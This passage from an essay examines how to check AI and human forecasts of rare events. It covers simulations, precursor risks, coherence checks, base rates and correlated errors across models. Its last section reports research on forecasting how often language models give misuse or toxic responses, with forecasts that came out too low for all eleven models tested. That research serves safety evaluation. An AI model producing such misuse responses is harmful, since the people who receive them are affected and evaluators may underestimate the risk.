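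What a forecast means also depends on the exact question. In the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland discusses a similar question, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay waits at least two years after publication, so Mayland gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, about twice the median of FRI's expert panel. The 2% will almost certainly earn a good score, because no proof from 2026 can meet the rule before 2028. But a reader who took it to mean that AI was unlikely to find a proof by 2027 would have been badly wrong.

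### Substitutes for a track record

Checking probabilities near 1% takes hundreds of outcomes, and lower ones take more, so users need other evidence, some of which can come from simulated worlds. If researchers replay a saved game 1,000 times, an event with a 0.5% chance should occur about five times, and one with a 0.05% chance about once in every 2,000 replays. Researchers who conclude that the chance is 0.5% whenever the event occurs at least twice in 1,000 replays would be wrong 9% of the time if the true chance is 0.05%, and 4% of the time if it is 0.5%. Alexander points out that researchers can also change one thing in a saved game and measure its effect. The town needs that kind of estimate too, because a precaution that prevents only half the loss requires twice the probability to justify it.

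A simulation can't show whether forecasting skill transfers to real events. The programmers decide how often a simulated city burns, and a model that has learned those rules may still forecast real fires poorly. Researchers could test whether the models that do best on simulated rare events also do best on real ones, but this check again requires a record of real events.

Questions about precursors bring some of the risk into a range where outcomes are common enough to check. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of developing a leak, a 5% chance of failing if it leaks and a 0.05% chance if it doesn't. Its total chance of failure is

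$$0.10\times 0.05 + 0.90\times 0.0005 = 0.545\%$$

More than 90% of this comes from dams that leak first. Inspectors can count leaks and track the leaking dams, so only the 0.05% remains hard to check. But the method depends on good conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025.

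Forecasters can also see a warning and update too little. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude made significant progress in August 2026 on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. On 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts that solved open problems, including one on a weaker form of the hypothesis. Yet Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof in November still came as a huge surprise. Mowshowitz notes that Metaculus forecasters had moved their expected date for a proof from the 2040s in July to about 2035 just before the announcement. This change was in the right direction but far too small, though some forecasters may not have updated their entries.

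Coherence checks can reveal forecasting errors without any outcomes. If a dam's risk is steady, a 0.05% chance of failure each year implies about 0.5% over ten years. If a model forecasts 0.05% for one year and 3% for ten, at least one of those forecasts is wrong. Likewise, the chance of more than 20,000 deaths can't exceed the chance of more than 10,000. De Neufville (2026) remarks in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add to 100%. But passing these checks doesn't show that a model forecasts well, because 0.05% for one year and 0.5% for ten are coherent even if both are ten times too low.

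Historical base rates can help check whether a forecast is too high or too low. If similar dams have failed at a rate of 0.5% a year, a forecast of 0.05% needs a specific reason, such as a recent rebuilding. For new kinds of event, the check can make a wrong forecast look right. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in the 25 years since the prizes began, a rate of about 4% a year, which is close to the forecasters' 5%. Mayland thought even 4% was too high because most of the problems are far older than the prizes, but neither calculation allows for a new kind of solver.

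For a dam or a loan, then, base rates and precursors deserve the most weight, because they rest on real outcomes.

When an event has no precedent, simulations and coherence checks can rule out some bad forecasters, but a user would still be wise to allow for the probability being several times higher than the model's estimate.

### When many users make the same mistake

Suppose 100 towns face the same decision, and each has a 10% chance of getting the mistaken forecast of 0.05%. If the towns use unrelated forecasters, about ten will go without the precaution. If they all use the same model, there is a 90% chance that every town is protected and a 10% chance that none is. The average number of unprotected towns is ten in both cases, but a shared emergency fund that could rescue ten towns might not be enough to rescue 100.

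Asking several models helps only as far as their errors differ. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance *σ*² and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ten independent forecasts, averaging cuts the variance by 90%. With a correlation of 0.8, it cuts it by only 18%.

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Astral Codex Ten also asked the two commercial forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Companies usually build such systems on a few leading models, which learn from much of the same text and can search the same web pages. The human's answer is a better check, but people read those pages too, and the best human and machine forecasters have been wrong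 in the same direction on AI progress.

### Forecasting a model's own failures

Estimating how often a model will itself misbehave is a different problem, because developers can directly measure the model's probability of giving a bad response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calculates that probability for each test prompt, fits a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in use. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

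*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers found no trend with size. Such errors can happen when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set. The forecasts came from a fitted line, not from the models' own judgement, so the result doesn't show whether larger models give better probabilities for events such as dam failures or epidemics.
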